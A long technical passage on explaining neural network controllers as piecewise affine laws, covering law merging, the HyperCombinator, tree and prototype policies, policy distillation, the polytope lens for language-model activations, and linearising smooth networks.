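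Step 3 is risky for a controller. In the four-region example, the top region has only three logged steps, so a threshold of 30 would merge it into the region below. Those three steps would have little effect on a law fitted to 300, so the controller would probably lose the strong push that keeps x below 6, even though the average error on the log would hardly change.

*Approximate explicit model predictive control via piecewise nonlinear system identification* (2016) uses a stricter rule, giving several regions the same parameters only if the fit stays within a set tolerance in each one. A rare region then counts as much as a common one, provided the data include it.

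### What a small error does to the closed loop

Even a merge with a small error everywhere can change how the plant behaves. For the two neighbouring regions of the two-input controller, the affine law with the smallest possible maximum error is

u2 = 0.696x1 + 0.508x2 + 0.094.

The merged law's error is at most 0.094 when both state variables are between −1 and 1. In the original loop every state converges to the origin, but with the merged law some do not. A state that starts at (1, 1) approaches the origin and then enters a cycle of three states, roughly (0.001, 0.001), (0.030, −0.047) and (0.005, −0.004). This happens because the merged law has an offset. Near the origin it applies an input of 0.094, which pushes the state away, while the original controller applies almost no input.

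Part of the old stability proof still holds. The original loop shortens the state to at most 0.822 of its length at every step, and the merging error can add at most 0.056. A state that starts within 1 of the origin must therefore end up within 0.056 / (1 − 0.822) = 0.31 of it. Fabiani and Goulart's stability conditions rest on the same kind of argument. The guarantee now covers a neighbourhood of the origin instead of the origin itself, and the bound of 0.31 is cautious, since the cycle stays within 0.056.

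Removing the offset gives u2 = 0.696x1 + 0.508x2. This law fits worse, with a maximum error of 0.188, but it makes a better controller. The merged mode has norm 0.57 and the other modes are unchanged, so all the norms are still below 1 and every state converges to the origin again. Both merged laws also give slightly negative inputs near (−1, 1), which the original controller never does. If the actuator cannot produce them, the engineer has to limit u2 at zero, which brings back a boundary between regions.

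In larger systems, imitation errors can have worse effects. Wabartha and Pineau trained networks with 32 hidden units to copy a successful Cheetah run policy, using a million of its recorded observations. The training error fell, but none of the copies could perform the task. They suggest that the copies may have made mistakes at a few key states. They did not merge regions, but a merge with a low average error could fail in the same way, because a controller's mistakes affect which states it reaches next.

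After an approximate merge, the engineer therefore has to check the new loop as if the controller were new, though the check may be easier because there are fewer modes. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Piecewise Affine Systems with Feasibility Guarantees* (2024) builds such a check into the design of an approximate MPC law, repeating the training until the controller is guaranteed to be feasible, meaning that it respects the constraints. When the horizon increased from 5 to 12 steps, the number of regions in the exact explicit controller grew steeply, while the number in the learned controller showed little relation to the horizon. The guarantee does not cover optimality, so the paper separately measures how far the learned controller's performance falls short of the exact optimum.

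## Controllers trained to use few affine laws

An engineer can limit a controller to a small number of affine laws, such as eight, before training it, instead of merging laws afterward. The controller then has to learn the task within that limit. Because the engineer reads the same laws that the controller runs, there is no merging error to check. Wabartha and Pineau designed the HyperCombinator to work this way.

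### How the HyperCombinator picks a law

A selector network takes the state x and picks one law from a list whose length the engineer sets in advance. The chosen law multiplies x by its gain matrix K_i and adds an offset b, and a tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1:

u = tanh(K_i x + b).

The affine law gives the exact sum inside the tanh. The control input follows that sum closely when the sum is small and levels off when it is large. The variables in x are physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds.

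The selector scores every law and picks the one with the highest score. This hard choice is difficult to train because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same and so provides no gradient. The HyperCombinator solves this with a Gumbel-Softmax layer. Suppose three laws have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The controller applies only the first law, as if the weights were 1, 0 and 0, but the training algorithm computes its gradient from the softmax weights. This approximation, called a straight-through gradient, affects only training. During updates to the controller, the layer also adds random noise to the scores, so the three laws win with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It adds no noise when the controller acts on the plant.

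All the laws share the offset b. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that this makes the laws less flexible, but consider them easier to interpret because every law gives the same input at x = 0. The two-unit controller has different offsets, so it could not meet this condition, although a single law inside a tanh would level off similarly. The benefit also depends on the variables. In the cartpole task, where a cart balances a pole, the state includes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, which are never both zero, so no real state has x = 0.

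The training objective rewards the entropy of the average choice over a batch of states, because otherwise the selector can learn to pick the same law everywhere. This entropy is 0 if every state gets the same law and ln 8, or about 2.08, if the states are spread evenly over eight laws. Because the reward uses the batch average, it does not penalise a definite choice at any one state.

A controller with few affine laws can still have many regions. In the robot control experiments, the selector has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, one more layer than the network it replaces. It can assign the same law to a huge number of separate regions, and an engineer cannot follow how it does so.

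The control input can also jump at a boundary, which never happens in a ReLU network. To test whether this makes the controller fragile, Wabartha and Pineau replaced its actions with random ones for 100 steps of a simulated run. The controller recovered about as well as an ordinary network. This test covers large disturbances, but not rapid switching between two laws when the plant stays near a boundary.

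### Results with 8 and 64 laws

Wabartha and Pineau trained the HyperCombinator with SAC on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots and simpler mechanical systems. They compared it with SAC's usual network after a million steps, using ten random seeds per task. The interquartile mean in the table averages the middle half of the scores, so a few unusually good or bad runs have little effect on it.

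| Controller | Interquartile mean (95% interval) | Tasks where it was at most 3% worse than SAC |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCombinator, 8 laws | 0.81 (0.78 to 0.83) | 57% |
| HyperCombinator, 64 laws | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) | 78% |
| SAC, no limit on laws | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.88) | |

The average performance loss is small, but the loss varies across tasks. The controller was more than 3% worse on ten of the 23 tasks with 8 laws, and on five of them with 64 laws.

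The HyperCombinator looks better on cheetah run than on other tasks, and Wabartha and Pineau used cheetah run to choose the selector's size and the weight of the entropy term. After a million steps, the controller with 8 laws scored higher than SAC, but SAC overtook it when they extended training to five million steps. When the task was to make a humanoid stand, both HyperCombinators levelled off several million steps before SAC. Reusing laws may speed up early learning, because an improvement to one law helps in many states, but SAC matched or beat the HyperCombinators given enough training.

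More laws usually improve the return, up to a point. On Walker walk, four laws were enough for an average return above 900. The return rose as the number of laws increased to 128, then fell at 256. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that learning to combine so many laws may be difficult.

The restriction hurt performance more in mazes, where a four-legged robot had to coordinate its legs and find its way to a goal. Wabartha and Pineau started from RIS, an algorithm that guides training with imagined intermediate goals. With 64 laws, the controller performed well in all four mazes. With 8 laws it usually solved only the simplest, a U-shaped corridor, and with 16 it usually solved an S-shaped one as well. All versions needed more training than RIS with its ordinary network and failed more often. Batch size may explain some of this gap, because memory limits forced Wabartha and Pineau to train the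 HyperCombinator with batches half as large.

### What the sequences of laws showed

Because the controller has only eight laws, an engineer can plot which one it uses at each step. On Cheetah run, the plot shows the controller repeating a cycle of laws in time with the robot's stride, keeping each law for several steps. Comparing the gains shows that two of the laws have the same signs for five of the state variables and opposite signs for another, so they respond to that variable in opposite directions.

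In cartpole, the controller has to swing a hanging pole up and then balance it. It balances the pole mainly with one law, which has a negative gain on the cart's velocity. When the cart moves right, the pole tends to tilt left, and this gain pushes the cart back to the left, under the pole. The same law has a large positive gain on cos θ, which Wabartha and Pineau take to be near zero when the pole is upright and positive when it leans right. The cart therefore moves towards the side where the pole is falling. Two other laws are almost identical, and the controller uses one only in the middle of a long stretch of using the other, so seven laws would probably be enough. The entropy term may keep the eighth in use.

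In one maze, the robot alternates between laws 0 and 1 to walk straight and between laws 2 and 3 to turn. It started one run with laws 2 and 3, and a video confirmed that it was initially facing the wrong way. Wabartha and Pineau worked out what each pair does by watching the robot rather than deriving its movement from the gains.

Such patterns do not always appear, and they can become less clear with more training. After half a million training steps, a controller with 64 laws had a clear repeating pattern and took 410 steps to get through the U-shaped maze. After two million training steps, it took 252 steps, but the pattern was much harder to see. In another maze, a controller with 16 laws reached the goal with no obvious pattern.

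### Trees that make the choice readable

A decision tree can replace the unreadable selector. Each branch tests a simple condition, such as whether the cart is left of its target position, and the results lead to a leaf that contains a linear formula.

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), Liu, Schulte and colleagues trained linear model U-trees to imitate a deep Q-network. Such a network estimates the Q-value of each action, the total future reward to expect after taking it, and the controller picks the action with the highest value. Liu and colleagues built one tree per action, with a linear formula for the Q-value in each leaf. When a formula fits poorly, the algorithm splits the leaf so that the Q-values within each part vary as little as possible.

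The reader can follow how each tree computes its Q-value, but still has to work out the action. Suppose that in a region where two leaves overlap, the formulas are 10 − 2θ for pushing left and 9 + 3θ for pushing right. The controller pushes right there when θ is above 0.2, a threshold that appears in neither tree. To find the complete rule, the reader has to overlay the trees and compare the formulas wherever their leaves overlap.

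The tree only approximates the original network, and a close fit to the Q-values does not guarantee similar behaviour. An error of 0.1 could change the chosen action if two Q-values are close, even though adding 5 to all of them would not. Liu and colleagues tested their tree on Mountain Car, Cart Pole and the video game Flappy Bird. Some competing trees predicted the Q-values better on Mountain Car and Flappy Bird, but theirs came closest to the original network's return.

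Other trees have linear formulas for the action itself. They are easier to use, although *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the size of such a tree limits how interpretable it is.

*SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) trains a tree of this kind directly by reinforcement learning. It builds on Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), which make hard choices when they run and use soft ones to compute gradients, much like the HyperCombinator's selector. ICCTs have a fixed shape, but SPLIT-PO gives every branch a gate that can switch it off, and a penalty on open gates encourages the tree to shrink during training. The engineer can also limit how many state variables each leaf uses. As in the HyperCombinator, a tanh limits the output.

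The results below are for Lunar Lander, where the controller fires two engines to land a spacecraft. A score above 200 counts as solving the task.

| Controller | Variables per leaf | Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT-PO | 1 | 3 | 130 ± 59 |
| SPLIT-PO | 2 | 1 | 245 ± 71 |
| SPLIT-PO | 3 | 3 | 248 ± 57 |
| SPLIT-PO | 8 (all) | 1 | 285 ± 21 |
| ICCT, reimplemented | 8 (all) | 8 | 279 ± 18 |
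| Neural network | | | 287 ± 14 |

The best SPLIT-PO controller for Lunar Lander has a single leaf, so it applies one affine law everywhere, with eight gains and an offset for each engine. It scores almost as well as a network with 69,124 parameters, which suggests that Lunar Lander is too easy to test whether trees can learn useful regions.

SPLIT-PO comes from a ten-week bachelor's thesis project, so its comparisons need caution. Hellouin de Menibus rewrote ICCT after failing to run the original code, had little time for tuning, and reports that training was sometimes unstable. SPLIT-PO also took longer to learn than the neural network. The single-law result would still be easy to check because the whole controller consists of 18 numbers and two tanh functions.

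Trees have done worse on harder tasks. Wabartha and Pineau tested π-PRL on Cheetah run. This method, by Qiu and Zhu, learns the shape of the tree along with its affine laws. After 15 million steps, it had learned a single affine law and its average return was below 400. An ordinary network trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm also stayed below 400, so the tree may not be the cause. When they trained π-PRL with SAC instead, it still performed worse than the eight-law HyperCombinator after the first 200,000 steps. This version also blended the outputs of several leaves, so no single law explained an action.

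### Choosing by similarity to known states

A controller can also compare the current state with a few stored examples. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, describe the idea as a list of rules of the form "if the state is close to this example, apply this action". Each example, or prototype, is a state s_i that the robot has actually visited, paired with a constant action a_i. The controller blends the actions, giving more weight to nearby prototypes:

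u = Σ w_i a_i / (1 + Σ w_i), where w_i = c_i exp(−τ‖x − s_i‖²).

The c_i are learned weights, and τ sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades. Because of the 1 in the denominator, the action defaults to zero when no prototype is near. During training, the controller adds random variation to u.

This formula is exact, but it is smooth, so the controller is not piecewise affine and the if-then reading is only approximate. Suppose one prototype at x = −1 has action 1, another at x = 1 has action −1, both c_i are 10 and τ is 1. At the second prototype, the controller applies −0.88 instead of −1 because the default action and the other prototype also contribute. At x = 0.5, it applies −0.68.

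With the most prototypes tested (20 or 40, depending on the task), the controller outperformed the neural network trained with PPO on five of seven simulated tasks and the one trained with TRPO, a related algorithm, on two. With the fewest (5 or 10), which Akrour and colleagues found much easier to inspect, it did worse than both networks on every task. On the Walker2D task, it never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

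The clearest explanation came from a one-legged hopping robot. Three of its ten prototypes accounted for most of its behaviour: one pushed off, one turned the ankle to level the foot, and one handled the landing. Three rules were enough to describe the final behaviour, but the robot needed more prototypes to learn it. When Akrour and colleagues started training with so few, it learned at most to stay upright.

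Performance often improved when Akrour and colleagues let gradient descent move the prototypes freely, instead of restricting them to real states, and added a constraint to maintain exploration. But some prototypes became impossible poses in which the robot's body overlapped itself, and their actions no longer explained how the robot moved.

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) distils a trained policy into several linear laws, each attached to a reference state, and applies the law whose reference state is nearest the current state. Training starts with a single law and splits a region when the law there performs too poorly. In the last iterations, only the laws change and the regions stay fixed.

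The method measures distance by adding up the absolute differences in each variable. If the reference states are (0, 0) and (4, 2), the state (1, 1) is at distance 2 from the first and 4 from the second, so the first law applies. This choice is exact and easy to check by hand. The boundary between the two regions has three straight pieces. It runs down the line x1 = 1 to the point (1, 2), diagonally to (3, 0), and then straight down. Because the boundary is made of flat pieces, the student is piecewise affine if its linear laws run without a final tanh. It still only approximates the policy it imitates.

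### Copying the decisions that matter

A small student policy cannot match a complex policy everywhere, so the distillation method determines which errors remain. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) keeps the nearest-state rule and the linear laws but also uses learned Q-values during distillation. Training then accounts for both the size of a difference in action and how much that difference would reduce the return.

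*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) applies the same principle to a student that does not divide the state space into regions. Its method, EXPLAIN, computes a linear score for every action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The student learns from recorded runs of an expert policy, both to match the expert's action probabilities and to choose actions with a high advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average value of following the expert from the same state. Where several actions have nearly the same advantage, the student can choose any of them with little loss in value.

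One test used a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, many of which produced the same force. Imitation alone gave a linear policy with a return close to the expert's, and including the advantage made the return higher on average and more consistent. On Mountain Car, where small errors matter less, imitation alone was enough. The formulas are exact for the student, but even a linear policy can be long, because 100 actions require 100 rows of weights.

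The best explanation came from a trading task, where the expert was a set of boosted decision trees. The student's weights amounted to one rule: buy if the buy orders at the best price level have more volume than the sell orders, and sell short if they have less. In a simulation without transaction costs, the student's profits were satisfactory compared with the expert's. Dispoto and colleagues say a key weakness of the method is that linear models have limited flexibility.

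These students are hard to rank by interpretability because reading a leaf is different from reading a prototype or a row of weights. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) translates different kinds of student into a common programming language, then compares how easily a person could simulate them.

### What a small controller says about a large one

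The LunarLander network that Yarbrough and colleagues converted has 734 regions, while SPLIT-PO landed the spacecraft with one law, though the two controllers may come from different versions of the task. On Cheetah run, eight laws did about as well as the roughly 950 that SAC used in a single run. Both comparisons suggest that a task can have a much simpler solution than the one an ordinary network learns.

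The simpler solution does not explain the network, however, because controllers with similar results can work differently. For the one-kilogram cart, the laws u = −2p − 3v and u = −6p − 5v both bring the cart to its mark without oscillating. When the cart is at rest one metre away, the first pulls it back with 2 newtons and the second with 6. The difference can also be larger, as Akrour and colleagues point out, because a simple policy may need a completely different strategy, such as crawling instead of running.

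To find out whether a network behaves like a particular small controller, an engineer has to compare their control inputs at the same states, not just their returns. This matters more when distillation focuses on important decisions, because it improves the student by letting it differ from the original wherever the difference reduces reward only slightly. The student can then earn a high return while acting differently from the original in many states. In the trading task, the volume rule explains how the student makes money, but it explains the expert only to the extent that the expert makes the same trades.

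The failed copies of the Cheetah run policy are weak evidence that the SAC network has no short description. Wabartha and Pineau also trained the copies on states the copies themselves had reached, a common remedy for imitation errors, but this did not help. However, each copy was a small ReLU network. Wabartha and Pineau did not try to fit eight laws and a large selector to the SAC network, so a close copy with few laws may still exist.

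An engineer who is free to choose the controller can avoid the problem by deploying the small one, if it performs well enough. Its laws then describe the running system. If the large network is already in use, the engineer still has to explain that network.

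## What the rewriting leaves unexplained

An engineer who has converted a large network exactly may still be unable to say why the controller changes its control law at a particular state. The region's inequalities specify where the law changes, but the reason, if there is one, comes from the task and the training, which the list of regions and laws does not include.

### Variables with zero gain that still decide the action

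In the left-hand cone of the two-input controller, both control inputs and all four gains are zero. The value of x2 still matters there, because changing it can move the state into a cone where the controller acts, and the direction of the change determines which inputs it uses. Someone who read only the gains would miss this. For example, the state (−1, 0.9) lies inside the left-hand cone. If x2 rises to 1.5, the state enters the upper cone and u2 becomes 0.602(−1 + 1.5), or 0.30. If x2 falls to −1.5 instead, the state enters the lower cone, where u1 is 0.30 and u2 is 0.18.

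The cone's inequalities, x1 < x2 < −x1, do contain this information. At (−1, 0.9), x2 has to rise by 0.1 or fall by 1.9 before either input changes. These thresholds are exact, and an engineer can report them next to the gains. They are less useful in a large network, because the law on the far side of a threshold may apply only over a short distance before the next threshold.

Tracing a boundary back to the weights does not explain why it should be there either. The line x2 = 0.265x1 is where the first output unit's sum, 0.252x1 − 0.952x2, is zero. The weights fully determine the slope, but an engineer still cannot tell whether the first input should switch off at that line, or what would go wrong if the slope were 0.3.

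The regions of an explicit MPC law can be explained, because each boundary marks where the set of active constraints changes and an engineer can name the constraint responsible. In *YANNs*, Braniff and Tian (2025) start from a piecewise affine law of this kind and construct a network that represents it exactly, without training. They report that the network runs substantially faster than the usual region-based calculation, and they call it fully explainable. That description is fair when the regions could already be explained before the network was built. Converting a trained network goes in the opposite direction, so the resulting boundaries have no prior explanation of this kind.

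Having fewer laws does not make the choice among them readable. The HyperCombinator has only eight, and Wabartha and Pineau say that it gives no causal account because its choice of law is not readable. They describe the policy as "interpretable conditioned on the choice of a sub-policy". The selector can use smooth units, because it outputs only the choice and the laws stay linear. The boundaries between the laws' regions could then curve, and no finite list of linear inequalities would describe them.

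### One unit, many rows

A table also doesn't show what its rows have in common. The two-input controller has five laws, but they all come from the same four steps. The controller turns the state anticlockwise by 45 degrees (W_1), sets negative coordinates to zero, turns the result by 30 degrees (W_2), and sets negative coordinates to zero again. The turns change lengths by about 1% or less.

This short description explains the slope of 0.265 and the ratio of 1.72 in the table, which otherwise look unrelated. In the right-hand cone, the first clipping changes nothing, so the state turns by 75 degrees in all, and its first coordinate becomes negative if it started more than 15 degrees above the x1 axis. The tangent of 15 degrees is 0.268, which matches the slope apart from rounding in the weights. In the lower cone, the first clipping leaves a vector along the horizontal axis. Turning that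 vector by 30 degrees gives coordinates in the ratio 1.73 to 1, so u1 is always about 1.72 times u2 there.

A table repeats information about any network, including the majority that do not reduce to two rotations. Suppose a network has two inputs, one output and a single layer of 64 units, and that no two of its 64 boundary lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The other 63 lines cut each line into 64 pieces, and each piece appears in the inequalities of two regions, so one unit's threshold appears 128 times in the table. Even without redundant inequalities, the table needs 6,243 numbers for its 2,081 laws and 24,576 for the inequalities, about 120 times as many as the network's 257 weights and biases. If an engineer changes one weight on a unit's input, every law on that unit's active side changes, and a reader who compares the old and new tables sees hundreds of separate edits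 with no sign of their common cause.

Karg and Lucia describe a more compact form, in which the network is an affine function of the state with added binary variables for the ReLUs. The two-unit controller becomes

u = 1 − γ1(x + 1) + γ2(x − 1),

where γ1 is 1 if x > −1 and otherwise 0, and γ2 is 1 if x > 1 and otherwise 0. One line replaces three rows, and each unit appears once. Solvers can work directly with this form, as in the mixed-integer programs that verify Lyapunov functions. People find it harder, because they have to work out which combinations of the binary variables occur and what the controller does in each, and those are the questions that the table answers.

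### The polytope lens

Research on image classifiers and language models has faced a similar choice between compact and exact descriptions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Many hidden units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore prefer to study directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer, rather than single units. On this view, each direction stands for one feature, such as fur, and a larger activation along it means that the feature is more strongly present.

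In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) object that treating features as directions in activation space ignores the ReLUs. In a purely linear network, doubling a layer's outputs would double everything downstream and leave the predicted class unchanged. With ReLUs, the doubling can push later units across their thresholds and so change which features later layers represent, as well as their strength. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

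Their alternative applies the region construction inside the network, taking the activations of a hidden layer as the input. The units from that layer onwards divide the space of these activations into regions, or polytopes, each with its own affine map. The activation pattern of those units, which they call a spline code, identifies the polytope. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in a single unit, so their maps are similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, and they test three predictions that follow from this.

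"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicts that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning. The paper looks for such regions by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and from the language model GPT-2. Most clusters had a single theme, such as one type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotion. Clustering also worked on the spline codes alone, which record only whether each unit is on or off. One cluster contained "http" and "https", and another contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

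This is weak evidence for regions over directions. As Black and colleagues note, nearest-neighbour search already depends on small regions having consistent meanings, so such clusters would appear under most theories. They also used a standard factorisation method to extract 64 directions from one layer of the smallest GPT-2, and those directions were largely consistent in meaning too.

Their second prediction is that boundaries are denser between inputs that differ in meaning. They measured density as the number of units that differ between two spline codes, divided by the distance between the two activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

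The last prediction is that, if boundaries limit the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where a scaled activation crosses a dense band of boundaries. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the activation and the origin, but the peak also appeared along random directions. The class often changed much farther out, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues conclude that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range, and count this prediction as partly supported.

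Black and colleagues acknowledge that replacing directions that hold everywhere with directions that hold only locally makes a network much harder to reason about, and they are "not sure" whether the gain is worth it. Clusters also cannot be combined. To describe vehicles of ten kinds in ten colours, a method based on directions needs 20 features, while clustering needs 100 clusters, because each activation belongs to only one cluster. They also acknowledge that clustering is not the right way to break a network into parts, and suggest looking for combinable features within the spline codes instead.

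Transformers, the networks behind language models, pose a further difficulty because they rescale their activations before each layer. This removes most of the information about scale and so favours directions. In an online discussion, Sharkey agreed that this seems reasonable but said that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. He added that polytopes are essentially directions if every boundary passes through the origin, and that they matter only for behaviour that a perfectly linear model cannot explain. The five-cone controller is a small example of the first point, because only the direction of the state determines its law. Transformers also multiply activations from different positions in a text, and Black and colleagues leave open how to define polytopes in that case.

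### Regions and directions since 2022

Most interpretability research still represents concepts as directions in activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a growing consensus around this approach and name the sparse autoencoder as the main tool, which expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They argue that some concepts have a curved or multi-dimensional shape, which this method splits across many directions without connecting them.

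Shafran and colleagues' own method also uses regions. It describes an activation as x ≈ μ_k + W_k z, where μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are ten directions in which activations vary within the region, and z gives the position along them. This resembles an affine law written around a state inside its region. They fitted up to 32,000 such regions to activations from the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as films. Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models' text better than sparse autoencoder features did in most settings. On average, they could not directly interpret 75% of the sparse autoencoders' active features from the context.

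These regions differ from the activation regions of a ReLU network. The researcher chooses how many there are, they overlap gradually, and W_k describes how the data vary within a region instead of how the later layers transform them. The results are evidence that local descriptions can work well in language models, but they are not evidence that ReLU boundaries are the right places to divide the space.

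Sharkey has since worked on a different method, which breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations. He describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The method starts from the shared weights, which a table of regions spreads across its rows.

This research is less useful for a controller with four named state variables than for an image classifier, because an engineer can already describe the controller's regions in physical terms. Grouping regions by activation pattern might still help. For example, an engineer could cluster the patterns in a walking robot's log and check whether the clusters match stages of a stride, such as a foot landing. The studies by Black et al. and Shafran et al. covered only image classifiers and language models, so whether this works for controllers is an open question.

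### Camera images and other large inputs

Gains are harder to interpret when the policy's inputs are pixels instead of physical variables. A policy that receives an 84-by-84 greyscale image has 7,056 gains for each control signal, and few of them mean anything on their own.

The gains can still be useful together. Suppose a camera has one row of five pixels, a bright dot marks a target, and the law in some region is

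u = −2p1 − p2 + p4 + 2p5,

where p1 to p5 are the brightness values. The gain on p4 means that the controller pushes harder to the right when pixel 4 brightens, which is true but unhelpful. When the dot slides from pixel 3 to pixel 4, p3 falls from 1 to 0 and p4 rises from 0 to 1, so u rises by 1. Every other step to the right has the same effect. The controller therefore steers towards the dot, with one extra unit of force for each pixel of distance.

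If the image p depends on the physical state x, the response to a small change in x is that change multiplied by K_i ∂p/∂x, where ∂p/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels. An engineer with a simulator can estimate this matrix by moving the robot slightly and rendering the scene again. Multiplying K_i by the matrix gives a short list of gains on positions and speeds. These gains may hold only over a short distance, though, because moving a dot by one pixel changes two inputs by their full range, which could easily take the image out of the region.

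The complete table is also infeasible when the input is large, although the law at a single state remains easy to compute. Black and colleagues studied one layer with 40,768 inputs. They could plot only a two-dimensional slice of its regions, and the boundaries in that slice were too dense for them to see any difference between classes.

A search can also spread out from one state without covering every region. *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (2024) uses Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, which the user can stop as soon as it finds a region with the desired property. An engineer could search this way for a dangerous law near a known state. Finding one would show definitively that it exists, but if the engineer stops the search early, the regions it never reached remain unchecked.

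### Controllers with memory

Some controllers also store information from one step to the next. Their input then depends on hidden variables as well as on the measured state, and those variables have no physical names. Here is one with a single memory variable m:

m(k) = max(0, 0.5 m(k−1) + x(k)), u(k) = −m(k).

If m starts at 0 and the measurements are 1, 2 and 1, then m becomes 1, then 2.5, then 2.25. The controller applies −1 at the first step and −2.25 at the third. The measurement x is 1 at both steps, so a table based on x alone cannot describe the controller.

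The rewriting still works if the state includes m, because the controller is piecewise affine in x(k) and m(k−1) together. Samanipour and Poonawala use this equivalence to analyse dynamical systems modelled as recurrent ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They search for Lyapunov functions that are themselves ReLU networks. An engineer can therefore prove stability without knowing what the hidden variables mean.

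It is sometimes possible to find out what they mean. While the unit in the example stays active, substituting the formula for m into itself repeatedly gives

u(k) = −(x(k) + 0.5 x(k−1) + 0.25 x(k−2) + …),

so m is a fading sum of past measurements. The same substitution works for any ReLU network with memory, provided that the reader fixes the activation pattern at every step. The difficulty is the number of cases, up to 2^(nT) for n units over T steps, so in practice an engineer would do this for one recorded run at a time.

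### Smooth activations

Many controllers and most language models use smooth units. Such a network has no affine regions, and an affine law computed at one state only approximates the network at other states. For example, the controller u = −tanh(x) is close to u = −x near zero. The error grows gradually, from 0.04 at x = 0.5 to 0.24 at x = 1, so no boundary marks where the formula stops being usable.

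An engineer can bound the error of an affine approximation. If the controller is a single tanh of the state, its second derivative never exceeds 0.77 in size, so the tangent at any state is wrong by at most 0.385 times the square of the distance from that state. At a distance of 0.1, the error is below 0.004. A full network needs a similar but longer calculation, and the bound may be far larger than the true error.

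Black and colleagues discuss another option, softening the regions so that each unit can be partly on and the law at a state is a weighted average of the laws for different patterns. GELU, a common smooth unit, is easy to write this way because it multiplies its sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 1 this probability is 0.84, so the output is 84% of the active law, z, plus 16% of the inactive law, 0. The average gives the correct output but not the correct gain. Averaging the slopes of the two laws gives 0.84, but the slope of GELU at z = 1 is 1.08 because the weight also rises with z.

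Losing the exact laws weakens explanations more than proofs. Detailleur and colleagues note that their stability method can handle units outside its exact polynomial descriptions by enclosing their graphs in larger sets. For a tanh unit whose input sum z is positive, one such set is 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 together with y ≤ z. At z = 1, this set allows every output y between 0 and 1, although the real output is 0.76. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) makes the general point that an inexact description of the units allows several outputs for one input. If a Lyapunov function decreases for all of them, it decreases for the real one. But the search for such a function can fail because of outputs that the controller never produces.

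### Ranking units inside a smooth network

*From Black-Box to White-Box*, by Jihoon Moon, ranks the hidden units of a linearised network using two measures from control theory. Controllability is how easily the inputs can move a part of the system, and observability is how strongly that part affects the outputs.

1. Choose an input and compute the slope of every unit there. These slopes replace the zeros and ones in the ReLU matrices S_l.
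2. Stack all the hidden outputs into one vector h. Compute B, which gives the response of each hidden output to a small change in the input, and C, which gives the effect of each last-layer output on the network's output.
3. Form BBᵀ for controllability and CᵀC for observability. For a system that evolves over time, these matrices, called Gramians, would also depend on how h changes from step to step, but here there is no such change.
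4. Multiply the two matrices. The eigenvectors of the product are internal directions, or modes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues measure their strength. Score each unit by its share in the strong modes.

Moon's simplest example has one input, one output and two hidden layers of two units each. At the input 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Unit | Response to the input | Direct effect on the output | Importance score |
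|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.191 |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | −0.238 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 |

The only mode has strength 0.288, which is also the network's ordinary gain (0.689 × 0.464 − 0.438 × 0.073 = 0.288). The nonzero strengths are always the singular values of the local gain matrix CB, so they add no information beyond the gains. The method adds only the list of units in each mode.

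That list ranks the units by their response to the input and ignores their effect on the output, because with a single input the mode is just B rescaled to length one. A first-layer unit that responded most strongly to the input would rank first even if it had no connection to the next layer. For the last layer, multiplying the two middle columns measures the effect on the output more directly. Unit 1 contributes 0.320 to the gain and unit 2 contributes −0.032, for a total of 0.288.

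A second example is a network with two inputs, two outputs, and two hidden layers of three GELU units each. At the input (0.3, −0.2), the network's two modes have strengths of 0.198 and 0.003, so both outputs respond almost entirely to one combination of the inputs. At (−2, −2), where many units are nearly off, the larger strength falls to 0.060 and several first-layer units lose most of their importance. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the analysis at each operating point.

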